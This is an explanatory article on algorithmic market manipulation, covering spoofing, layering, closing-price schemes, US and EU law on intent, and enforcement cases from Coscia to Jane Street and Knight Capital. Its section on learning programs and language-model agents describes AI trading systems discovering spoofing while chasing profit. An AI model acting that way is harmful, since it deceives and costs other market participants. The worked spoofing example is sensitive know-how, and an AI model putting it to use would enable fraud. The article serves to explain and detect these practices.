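# Algorithmic market manipulation by people and by autonomous trading systems: responsibility and detection

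## How orders and trades can manipulate a market

Market manipulation is trading, or spreading information, that gives other people a false picture of an asset's supply, demand or price, or that pushes the price to an artificial level. The manipulator usually profits by buying for less or selling for more than an undisturbed market would have allowed. Manipulation is older than computers, but programs now send and withdraw most of the orders on large exchanges, often within thousandths of a second, and people can write programs to mislead a market. Regulators and courts have punished people for this, mostly on proof of what the program's author intended. Newer trading systems choose their own tactics, by trial and error or by planning in ordinary language, and can produce the same orders without being told to. Who is responsible for those orders, and how they can be detected, depends on how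 exchanges work and on the exact wording of the offences.

### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, which lists all the waiting limit orders for one asset. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price, and it stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no stated price and trades immediately against the best limit orders on the other side. The best bid is the highest price among waiting buy orders, the best offer is the lowest price among waiting sell orders, and the spread is the gap between them. The earliest order at a given price usually trades first.

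Traders can normally see the total size of the orders waiting at each price in the order book, but not who placed them. A large volume of sell orders suggests that the price may fall, and many trading programs use the balance between buy and sell orders to forecast short-term price moves. Because cancelling an order usually costs little or nothing, a trader can place orders and cancel them before they trade, changing what others see without buying or selling any shares.

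### A spoof, step by step

Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. For example, a hypothetical stock's order book might hold 1,000 shares at each of three buy prices and three sell prices.

| Price | Side | Before | With the false order | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.06 | sell | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.05 | sell | 1,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 |
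| $10.04 | sell | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.01 | buy | none | 1,000 (real) | none |
| $10.00 | buy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $9.99 | buy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $9.98 | buy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The spoofer starts with no shares. She places a real order to buy 1,000 at $10.01, which makes her the best bid. Then she places a false order to sell 20,000 at $10.05. She chooses that price because a buyer would have to buy the 1,000 shares offered at $10.04 and the 1,000 already queued at $10.05 before reaching hers. The order book now shows 23,000 shares for sale and 4,000 wanted. A trading program that forecasts from this balance predicts a lower price and immediately sells its owner's 1,000 shares to the spoofer at $10.01. She then cancels the false order, perhaps half a second after placing it, and the book looks as it did at the start.

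She then reverses the process to sell. She offers her 1,000 shares at $10.03 and places a false order to buy 20,000 at $9.99. The book seems to be full of buyers, somebody's program buys her shares at $10.03, and she cancels the false order. She makes two cents a share, or $20 before fees. If she can repeat that 500 times in a day, she makes $10,000.

The two real trades are ordinary, and someone who left orders at $10.01 and $10.03 and waited could have earned the same $20. The false orders let the spoofer trade sooner, by misleading a seller and then a buyer into trading when she wanted them to. She did take a risk. If an impatient buyer had wanted 10,000 shares while the false sell order stood, 8,000 of them would have come from the spoofer, who had none to sell.

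### Other ways to mislead or move a market

Layering is spoofing with several false orders at successive prices. In the example, the spoofer would spread her 20,000 shares across prices from $10.05 to $10.08, which looks more like many sellers than one large order does.

Benchmark manipulation is trading to move a reference price, such as a closing price, on which one's other holdings depend. A trader may accept a $5,000 loss from overpaying for shares in the last minute of the day if this adds $50,000 to the value of their contracts that settle at the closing price. The European Commission's list of manipulative practices also includes a version that requires no trades, in which traders enter large orders a few minutes before an auction sets the price and withdraw them seconds before the order book freezes (EUR-Lex, 2021).

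In a pump and dump, the manipulator buys an asset, pushes its price up by further buying or by promotion, and sells to the buyers this attracts. "Trash and cash" is the reverse scheme, in which the manipulator profits by pushing the price down.

Wash trading is trading with oneself, or with a partner in the scheme, to create a false appearance of activity. The trades transfer shares on paper, but ownership and risk do not change.

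The list in EUR-Lex also contains momentum ignition, which means placing orders or trades likely to start or strengthen a trend, so that others extend it and the trader can exit at a good price. This case is awkward because it may involve no cancelled order or false statement. A program with a good model of how other traders respond to its buying could end up doing this even if nothing in its code looks like a trick.

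### Why honest traders cancel too

A market maker is a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between its two prices. Suppose one offers to buy at $10.00 and to sell at $10.04. Whenever the price of a related asset moves, it must change both offers or lose money to faster traders, and each change means two cancellations and two new orders. If it changes its offers fifty times for each trade it makes, it cancels about 99 of every 100 orders. Because legitimate market makers can cancel this often, a high cancellation rate alone is not enough to identify a spoofer.

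The sequence of events does not clearly distinguish a market maker from a spoofer either. When the market maker's buy order trades, it has good reasons to lower its prices, because it now holds shares it wants to pass on and whoever sold them may have known something it didn't. So it cancels its sell orders and puts them back a cent or two lower. The record then shows sell orders, a purchase, and the sell orders cancelled, as a spoofer's record would. The differences are of degree. The market maker's sell orders are about as large as its buy orders, they return at once at a new price, and some of them trade. A careful spoofer could imitate all of that up to a point.

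Annex I of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), lists warning signs for investigators to consider but says they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. It stated in 2013 that, when judging whether orders were spoofs, it would weigh the market context, the person's pattern of trading and how often the orders filled. Order data can make a spoof look very likely, but to settle a case investigators have usually also wanted evidence from outside the order book, such as a message or the program's specification.

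### Two kinds of legal definition

Some offences depend on the trader's state of mind, which lawyers call intent or scienter. Others are judged by the signal or price the trading produced, whatever the trader's purpose, which is called an effects-based test.

The American ban on spoofing in futures markets belongs to the first group. Congress added it in 2010, and the futures trader Michael Coscia was the first person a jury convicted under it. The U.S. Code's *§ 6c. Prohibited transactions* defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". It is one of three disruptive practices the section lists, and the CFTC applies a different mental standard to each. Trading at a price worse than the best one available is an offence regardless of intent. Disrupting the closing period requires at least recklessness, meaning conduct so careless that it is hard to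 believe the person was unaware of it. Spoofing requires more than recklessness. Under the CFTC's interpretation, a single false order is enough if the trader intended to cancel it before execution, but cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful.

Spoofing depends on the trader's intent to cancel, but many honest programs also place orders that they will cancel unless somebody accepts them within a few milliseconds, and in a loose sense their owners expect to cancel nearly all of them. *Was that trader really 'spoofing'?* (2016), an article from the US law firm Thompson Coburn, presents the argument that the words "the intent to cancel" cover only an unqualified intention, and that a wider reading would make the statute unconstitutionally vague. Trading firms had asked the CFTC for a more mechanical rule that would exempt any order that ran a real risk of trading. The Commission's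 guidance contains no such exemption, and under it even an order that traded in part can be a spoof. That seems right, because the 20,000 shares in the example above were at some risk of trading the whole time.

US securities law, which governs shares, also defines manipulation mostly by purpose. Section 78i of title 15 of the U.S. Code forbids trades without a change of ownership if they are made "for the purpose of" creating a misleading appearance of active trading. It also forbids a series of price-moving trades made to induce others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act is the general provision against manipulation and deceit. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court read the word "manipulative" in that section as connoting intentional or willful conduct. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Court held that the securities regulator, the SEC, must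 also prove scienter under section 10(b), though not under two clauses of the older Securities Act of 1933.

FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, makes an exception by defining one form of prohibited trading purely by a sequence of facts, without mentioning intent. Under FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, a firm breaks the rule if, in a frequent pattern, a party enters several limit orders on one side of the market at various prices, supply and demand then change, the party trades on the other side, and it cancels the original orders. The rule binds only FINRA's members, and the requirement of a frequent pattern spares market makers who occasionally produce the same sequence by accident.

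Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes any transaction, order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article expressly covers placing and cancelling orders by algorithm. A charge can rest on these effects without alleging a purpose, but traders have a defence if they establish that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted. Knowledge does matter when someone spreads information or supplies false figures for a benchmark, but it is enough that the person "ought to have known" that the information was false.

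EU rules on market manipulation still depend partly on intent. A sell order for 20,000 shares that anyone could have accepted was a real offer while it stood. It was misleading because its owner meant to cancel it, so it is hard to define "false" here without referring to some kind of plan. The European Commission's description of layering and spoofing, restated in its *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), still includes the phrase "orders with no intention to be executed". (The same act lets investigators measure the warning signs over much less than a day, which is sensible when the whole manoeuvre takes half a second.) Under the EU directive reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014), member states must make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. Manipulation without intent may therefore lead to an administrative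 fine in the EU where a US prosecutor would have no spoofing case.

Both legal systems apply to persons. The EU regulation defines a person as a human being or a legal entity such as a company, so a program cannot commit the offence itself. Where the law requires intent, that intent must belong to a person.

### From fixed rules to systems that plan

How much of that somebody's intent one can expect to find depends on how the program came by its behaviour.

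When a program follows fixed rules, a person decides every element of the spoof, and the code records those decisions. For example, the program may place an order to sell 20,000 shares when the real buy order goes in, then cancel it when the buy order trades. This is designed manipulation, which a person chooses and either writes into a program or carries out with one.

Tuning parameters loosens the connection between what a person intends and what the program does. The person writes the form of the rule but leaves some numbers open, and a search over past or simulated trading picks the values that earned most. For example, the search might set a market-making program's buy order size, sell order size and delay before cancelling. A person who expected about 1,000, 1,000 and two seconds may get back 1,000, 20,000 and half a second. Nobody explicitly programmed the resulting spoof, but somebody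 did let the search choose order sizes that differed twentyfold.

Reinforcement learning, which means training a program by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, leaves more open still. At each moment the program receives a description of the situation (the book, its own holdings) and picks an action from a menu, such as placing an order of some size at some price, cancelling, or waiting. A reward function, the formula that scores each outcome, returns a number, typically the change in the value of the account. The program keeps an estimate of how much each action earns in each situation, mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and now and then tries another at random. After each try it adjusts:

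new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward − old estimate)

where *a* is a small step size, say 0.1. (Full versions add to the reward the estimated value of the situation that follows, so that an action can get credit for profits that come later.) Treat the whole spoof from the example as one action with an initial estimate of zero. The program stumbles on it once, earns $20, and the estimate rises to $2. A second success takes it to $3.80, and after twenty it stands above $17. If patient market making earns $5 in the same time, the program will by then be spoofing whenever it can. The formula contains nothing about deception. Twenty dollars from a misled seller count the same as twenty from a willing one.

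People still choose the actions a learning program can take, its reward, any penalty for cancelling orders, and where it trains. A program that trains on a plain replay of recorded markets can hardly learn to spoof, because the recorded traders do not react to its orders. Spoofing can be profitable only if other traders respond, as in a live market or a simulator with reactive traders.

A language-model agent uses a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) to plan and act, here by trading or posting. The person who sets up the agent gives it a written goal, connects it to a trading account and perhaps to news or social media, and sets limits. Another company has usually trained the model. The agent may arrive at spoofing without trial and error, because the text such models train on includes descriptions of it. Unlike a reinforcement learner,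 it may also write out its plan.

Manipulation is discovered rather than designed when a system arrives at it while pursuing a general goal such as profit, without a person choosing it. Systems that follow fixed rules have almost no scope for this, but the scope grows with each step towards agents that plan. The distinction can still be hard to draw in a particular case. The deployer, the person or firm that puts the system into a market, may have seen in the test logs that it placed and cancelled orders for 20,000 shares around every real purchase, and switched it on anyway. The program discovered that tactic, but the deployer then chose to use it.

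## Cases against people who designed manipulative programs

In most of the cases that regulators and prosecutors have won, a person had chosen the tactic before any program carried it out. Investigators could therefore look for that person's purpose in emails, instructions to programmers, witnesses' accounts and the orders themselves. They have not always found enough evidence, and a programmer in Illinois and two day traders in Norway went free.

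### Michael Coscia

Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, ran two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader for about ten weeks starting in August 2011. The CFTC (2013) found that he had used them to spoof in 18 futures contracts, including crude oil, corn and foreign currencies.

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit's appeal opinion, describes a round of copper futures trades that took about two-thirds of a second. In the exchange's notation for copper, one price step is 5. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, a little above the market, and his software placed large buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. Someone bought his five contracts. The software then bid for five at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Someone sold him five, and the software cancelled the large orders. He gained one price step, worth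 $12.50 a contract, on five contracts, for a total of $62.50. Coscia's software did this tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made him $1.4 million.

The firms that lost money could not see who was responsible, because futures trading is anonymous. A witness from the trading firm Citadel told the jury that the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from Teza Technologies put its loss at $10,000 in an hour. Some traders left the market. But the exchanges knew who had placed each order. John Redman, a compliance director at Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), where Coscia also traded, testified that traders there normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes with completely different rates, and Redman found nobody else who did this in the period.

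Prosecutors showed the jury how far his orders differed from other people's, and from each other.

| Measure | Coscia's figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders that traded, ICE | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
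| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other participants |
| Share of all cancellations in Brent crude futures, ICE | 96% | 4% for everyone else together |

Coscia's lawyers replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and a high cancellation rate is weak evidence of manipulation. But his small orders were over 400 times as likely to trade as the large ones he placed beside them, which is much harder to explain as honest trading.

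Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that he could use to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean getting a reaction from other people's algorithms. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or when the small order had traded in full, or as soon as somebody accepted part of a large order.

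That last rule is the most telling, because a trader who wants 50 contracts and gets five has no obvious reason to withdraw the other 45. A cautious market maker might do so, but it would apply the same rule to its small orders, and Coscia's program did not. When CFTC lawyers asked him why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that there was less risk that way, which he had thought was common sense. He had also told the CFTC that he had learned from years of watching the screen that people trade more when one side of the market is much larger than the other.

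Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could accept them and some people did. Two district judges had accepted similar arguments in other cases, reasoning that a bid its owner will honour misleads nobody. The Seventh Circuit distinguished those cases because neither involved a program built to create an illusion of demand while avoiding trades. It also distinguished Coscia's orders from fill-or-kill orders, which an exchange cancels unless they trade in full at once. The judges wrote that traders who place fill-or-kill orders intend them to trade if possible, whereas Coscia meant from the start to cancel every large order.

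A fill-or-kill order at an unattractive price is nearly certain to be cancelled, as Coscia's orders were, but its owner wants it to be filled. Coscia had paid for software that withdrew his orders when they were likely to be filled. The judges did not rely on this difference alone. They held that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but that a reasonable jury could infer the intent from all of it together.

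Coscia and his firm, Panther Energy Trading, were held responsible for the scheme, while Park appeared only as a witness. In July 2013 Coscia and Panther settled with the CFTC for a $1.4 million penalty, the return of $1.4 million in profits and a one-year trading ban. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Coscia about $900,000 for his trades on ICE's European exchange, and the group that owns the Chicago exchange fined him a further $800,000. A jury convicted him on all counts of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody could trace the thousands of anonymous trades to the people who had lost money on them, so the judge used Coscia's gain in place of their losses when calculating the sentence. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2017, the first time a federal appeals court had interpreted the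 spoofing ban (*Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

### Navinder Sarao and Jitesh Thakkar

Sarao traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). He mostly traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted to spoofing from 2009 to 2014, both by clicking his mouse and by using automated functions.

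Most of the money came from a function that prosecutors called dynamic layering. It typically placed five sell orders at successive prices, with the nearest at least two price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the function moved all five orders with it, usually in less than half a second, so buyers hardly ever reached them. Sarao's orders could stay in place for a long time because they were farther from the market than Coscia's large orders, which had to be cancelled quickly. On 10 March 2014 he placed five orders of 300 contracts each, worth about $140 million in total, at 9:34 a.m. and cancelled them at 11:00 without a single contract trading. A screen only for orders lasting a fraction of a second would have missed them.

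Another function let Sarao place false orders at the best price. Whenever another trader joined the queue behind his order, the function added one contract to it, which sent it to the back again because an order that grows loses its place in the queue. He also placed orders by hand for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the exchange allowed, and usually cancelled them within two seconds.

| Technique | Use | Admitted gain |
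|---|---|---|
| Dynamic layering | 3,653 activations, 19,888 orders | $9.67 million |
| Back of the queue | 758 activations, about 2,136 orders | $1.32 million |
| 2,000-contract orders by hand | about 802 orders | $1.88 million |

Exchange staff questioned Sarao about his orders in 2009 and 2010 but did not stop him. A private trader who had studied recorded order data later reported the pattern to the CFTC through a whistleblower lawyer. In May 2014 the FCA sent Sarao a questionnaire at the CFTC's request. He replied that he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, though he had done so thousands of times. British police arrested him in April 2015.

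The evidence of his intent was strong even before he confessed. According to the US criminal complaint, he asked a software vendor in 2009 for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it, which a trader who wants to sell would not do. The back-of-the-queue function is just as hard to explain as part of a real attempt to sell, since it gives up the one advantage of having ordered early.

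Newspapers called Sarao the flash crash trader, after the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. His spoofing seems at most to have made a fragile market somewhat more fragile. In 2010 the CFTC and the SEC traced the crash mainly to a fund company's automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, by a program that sold at a fixed share of recent trading volume regardless of price. Their report did not mention a spoofer. Five years later, US authorities alleged that Sarao had contributed by adding to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. He admitted that he had activated the layering function about 14 times that day and that its orders made up over 20% of the sell side of the book on average while it was running, but he did not admit to causing the crash. He had also used the function on 4 and 5 May, when nothing comparable happened,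 and on 6 May he switched it off shortly before the steepest part of the fall. In 2017 the economists Eric Aldrich and Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the day from order data and judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash.

Sarao first faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. The CFTC's civil settlement added a penalty of twice that amount. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention, after the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked her to spare him more prison because he had cooperated. He had taken investigators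 through videos of his trading and taught them to recognise spoofing in an order book. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that the government then reprogrammed its detection software with what it had learned from him.

As part of that cooperation, Sarao testified against Jitesh Thakkar, whose Illinois company, Edge Financial Technologies, had built the software with the back-of-the-queue function. Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At the trial in Chicago the next year, nobody seriously disputed that Sarao had used the software to spoof. The prosecutors had to show that Thakkar knew what Sarao meant to do with it and had agreed to help, or at least wanted him to succeed.

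Sarao's testimony did not establish any such agreement, and Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the jury began its deliberations. The jurors could not agree on the remaining counts, with ten of the twelve reportedly for acquittal, and the government dropped the case. Most of the jurors evidently wanted proof that Thakkar had done more than guess what the function was for, though one could argue that he must have guessed, since a function that gives up its user's place in the queue has so few honest uses. The prosecutors could not show that Sarao had told Thakkar plainly what the orders were for, as Coscia had told his programmer.

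### Athena Capital Research

The SEC (2014) sanctioned Athena, a New York trading firm that managed about $40 million, for the timing of real trades. Athena cancelled no orders and was willing to honour every offer it made.

Nasdaq ends each day with an auction that sets closing prices, and it keeps them near the prices in ordinary trading just before the close. Ten minutes before the end, it begins to announce which shares have more buyers than sellers for the auction, or the reverse. Suppose buyers want 10,000 more shares of a company than sellers are offering. Athena would commit to selling 10,000 in the auction and would then have to buy 10,000 in the ordinary market before the close. With invented numbers, it might buy 4,000 at $20.00 during those ten minutes and the other 6,000 in the last two seconds, pushing the price from $20.00 to $20.06 and paying an average of $20.03 for the late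 shares. If the auction then closed at $20.06, Athena would make $240 on the early shares and $180 on the late ones. If the late purchases did not move the price, it would make nothing.

Athena called its late-trading algorithm Gravy. From June to December 2009, the firm accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares in the last seconds before the close on almost every trading day, and the SEC found that it had manipulated the closing prices of thousands of stocks. One serious risk was that the auction wouldn't take Athena's shares and the firm would have to hold them overnight, which its staff called being "stuck". To reduce that risk, the firm added algorithms called Collars, which gave its auction orders priority over competing ones. Over 98% of Athena's orders in the auction then traded at least in part.

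The SEC credited FINRA with assistance but did not say what first drew attention to the firm. The charges came about five years after the trading. White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014) suggested that either the volume of data had delayed the regulator or the regulator had only recently turned its attention to such firms.

Athena's emails made an innocent explanation of its trading hard to believe. A firm in its position could have said that it had to buy the shares anyway, and that waiting reduced the chance of being left with them if the imbalance disappeared. But after a day when Gravy had made only about a quarter of its planned purchases and the price had not moved, a manager wrote to another manager and the chief technology officer, "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings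 First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014) quotes that message from the SEC's order. The next day, Gravy made 60% of its planned purchases, according to a post in the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law. Other emails included the phrases "dominating the auction" and "owning the game".

Nasdaq also sent out an automated alert that it would report to FINRA any suspicious orders around the close. Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it to two managers with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose." The SEC found that Athena had tried to keep its orders large enough to move the price and small enough not to attract regulators. "Enough size" is ambiguous on its own, but a firm that thought its trading was ordinary would have had little reason to worry about a general warning against manipulation.

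The SEC charged only Athena, not the people who wrote the emails. The firm accepted a censure and paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. Because it settled, no court decided whether its trading would have been manipulation without the emails.

### Jane Street in India

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) is now trying to prove a similar scheme against a much larger company, the US trading firm Jane Street. SEBI has trading records but, as far as anyone has reported, no incriminating messages. Jane Street made $4.3 billion in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). On 3 July 2025 SEBI issued an interim order accusing four Jane Street companies of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025. Options on the index expired on each of those days, according to Kansal's (2025) summary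 of the order.

An option's final value depends on the level of the index at expiry, and the market for Bank Nifty options was far larger than the market for the shares in the index. SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024. In the first half of that session, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth over 43.7 billion rupees (about $525 million), The Tribune reported. SEBI alleged that this held the index up while Jane Street built a much larger position in options that would pay off if the index fell. Later in the day the firm sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. SEBI calculated that the firm lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and gained about 7.3 billion on the options. SEBI also alleged that on a few other days the firm traded heavily in one direction late in the session to move the level at which the options settled.

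The case began with press reports in April 2024 about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former employees of taking a valuable trading strategy to a competitor. The strategy involved Indian options, and SEBI began examining it. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) warned the firm in February 2025, and SEBI treated Jane Street's continued trading as a sign of bad faith.

Jane Street told its staff in a letter, reported by Business Standard, that the trades were "basic index arbitrage". Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or something equivalent, where it is expensive. If eager buyers push option prices up until they imply an index level of 46,500, while the bank shares add up to 46,000, an arbitrageur can buy the shares, sell the index through options, and profit when the gap closes, whichever way the market moves. Buying the shares pushes up their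 prices as a side effect. On this account, the morning buying and the bet against the index were two parts of the same ordinary trade.

The size of the options position weakens this defence. In arbitrage the two positions roughly offset each other, so when the index falls, the trader loses about as much on the shares as they gain on the options. SEBI calculated that on 17 January the options position was about seven times as large as the position in shares and futures, so most of it was a bet on a fall. Jane Street may lawfully bet that an overpriced index will drop, so SEBI has to show that the firm's buying was meant to raise the price it was betting against, or at least had that effect. Indian rules make this somewhat easier than American ones would, because they define fraud to include acts committed "whether in a deceitful manner or not". SEBI has still argued that the firm meant to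 raise the price, mainly because the trading made no economic sense otherwise.

Jane Street is contesting the case before the Securities Appellate Tribunal. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, argued in October 2026 that shares in the index had risen while the firm was selling them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). This is limited evidence against manipulation, because the shares might have risen further without those sales, and nobody observed the price they would have reached. If it happened often, though, it would weaken the claim that Jane Street could steer the index.

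Jane Street's better argument may be that earlier reviews found no evidence of manipulation. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) describes the two reports the firm cites, one by NSE in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later. They covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the day SEBI chose as its main example. SEBI then set up a new team in December 2024 after a complaint. Jane Street wants to see that complaint, the correspondence between SEBI and NSE, and order records that identify its counterparties.

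According to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, SEBI's counsel answered that SEBI had handed over the material it relied on and more than 10 gigabytes of data, and that the names of counterparties were irrelevant because nobody had alleged collusion. He said the firm should explain its trades, and that if it could satisfy SEBI, the order would "probably be vacated". In practice, Jane Street would have to supply the evidence of its purpose that SEBI's trading data cannot provide.

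SEBI's order barred the firm from Indian markets until it deposited 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, which SEBI considers unlawful gains. Jane Street paid the money into an escrow account, and SEBI lifted the ban on 18 July 2025, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reported that the tribunal heard both sides on the documents that month and reserved its decision. It had not ruled by early December. SEBI still describes its work as an investigation, so 17 months after the order there is no decision on whether Jane Street manipulated any market.

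### Gotbit's bots and the Norwegian day traders

The crypto firm Gotbit sold wash trading as a service. Companies that had issued a new token paid Gotbit to trade the token with itself, so that the volume would look large enough to attract buyers and get the token listed on bigger exchanges. Gotbit's software spread the trades across many accounts to hide their common owner. US prosecutors in Boston charged the firm and its Russian founder, Aleksei Andriunin, in October 2024. They hardly needed to infer his purpose, because he had described the business in a 2019 interview and the firm's records separated the volume it had created from genuine market volume. Andriunin pleaded guilty in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to eight months in prison that June. Gotbit forfeited about $23 million in cryptocurrency and received five years' probation.

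Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby had no software of their own. They noticed that a program run by the US broker Timber Hill, which quoted prices for thinly traded shares in Oslo, raised its price by the same amount after any purchase, regardless of size. They made several small purchases to push the price up, then sold a large number of shares to the program at the higher price. They also did the reverse. Oslo's district court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. Both men clearly meant to move the price, but their trades were real and the program's owner had decided how it would respond to them. The Supreme Court reached this result even though Norwegian law followed the EU's effects-based wording, which does not require proof of purpose. The acquittal is also hard to reconcile with Coscia's conviction, since both schemes profited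 from other people's predictable algorithms. One difference is that Coscia misled those algorithms with orders he planned to cancel.

### What proved purpose

| Case | Main evidence of purpose | How far a court tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia | The programmer's testimony, the cancellation rules, order statistics | Jury conviction, upheld on appeal |
| Sarao | Functions that kept orders from trading, his false reply to the FCA, his confession | Guilty plea |
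| Thakkar | The function he built, Sarao's testimony | Acquittal on one count, hung jury on the rest |
| Athena | Internal emails, read alongside its share of late trading | Settlement without admission |
| Jane Street | Trading statistics | Undecided |
| Gotbit | The founder's interview, the firm's own records | Guilty plea |
| Larsen and Veiby | The trades themselves | Conviction, then acquittal |

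The cases are few, and the defendants who settled or pleaded guilty may have done so because the evidence against them was unusually strong. Of the defendants who went to trial, only Coscia stayed convicted, and prosecutors had every kind of evidence against him. Order statistics did much to single him out, but SEBI's case against Jane Street, which relies almost entirely on them, shows how long a dispute can last with little other evidence. Code was most convincing as evidence when someone could explain its purpose. Thakkar's function was about as suspicious as Coscia's cancellation rules, but Thakkar's jury heard of no instruction like the one Coscia had given Park.

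If an automated search had produced Coscia's cancellation rules by testing what would have been profitable in the past, the jury would have seen the same statistics on his orders, but no programmer could have testified that Coscia wanted a decoy.

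## Penalties for trading programs that did harm nobody intended

Regulators don't need a witness like Coscia's programmer if they charge a firm with failing to control its programs properly rather than with manipulation. They have brought such charges against firms whose software sent orders that nobody at the firm wanted, and against firms that let other people's orders through without monitoring them.

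### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), one of its routers, a program called SMARS, split orders from Knight's other systems into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges until the full order was filled. The router still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

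In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

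On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. While the market was open, Knight's staff looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

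Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. An effects-based test might have treated this as manipulation, but the SEC did not allege that Knight had any purpose to manipulate.

The SEC relied instead on its Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. Such a broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. These controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated, and they must ensure compliance with regulatory requirements. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

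To prove a breach, the SEC has to show that the controls were missing or inadequate, but not that anyone wanted the orders or even that anything went wrong. It found that Knight had been in breach since July 2011, more than a year before the accident. The order calls the breach "willful", but according to a footnote this means only that a person knew what they were doing, not that they knew they were breaking a rule.

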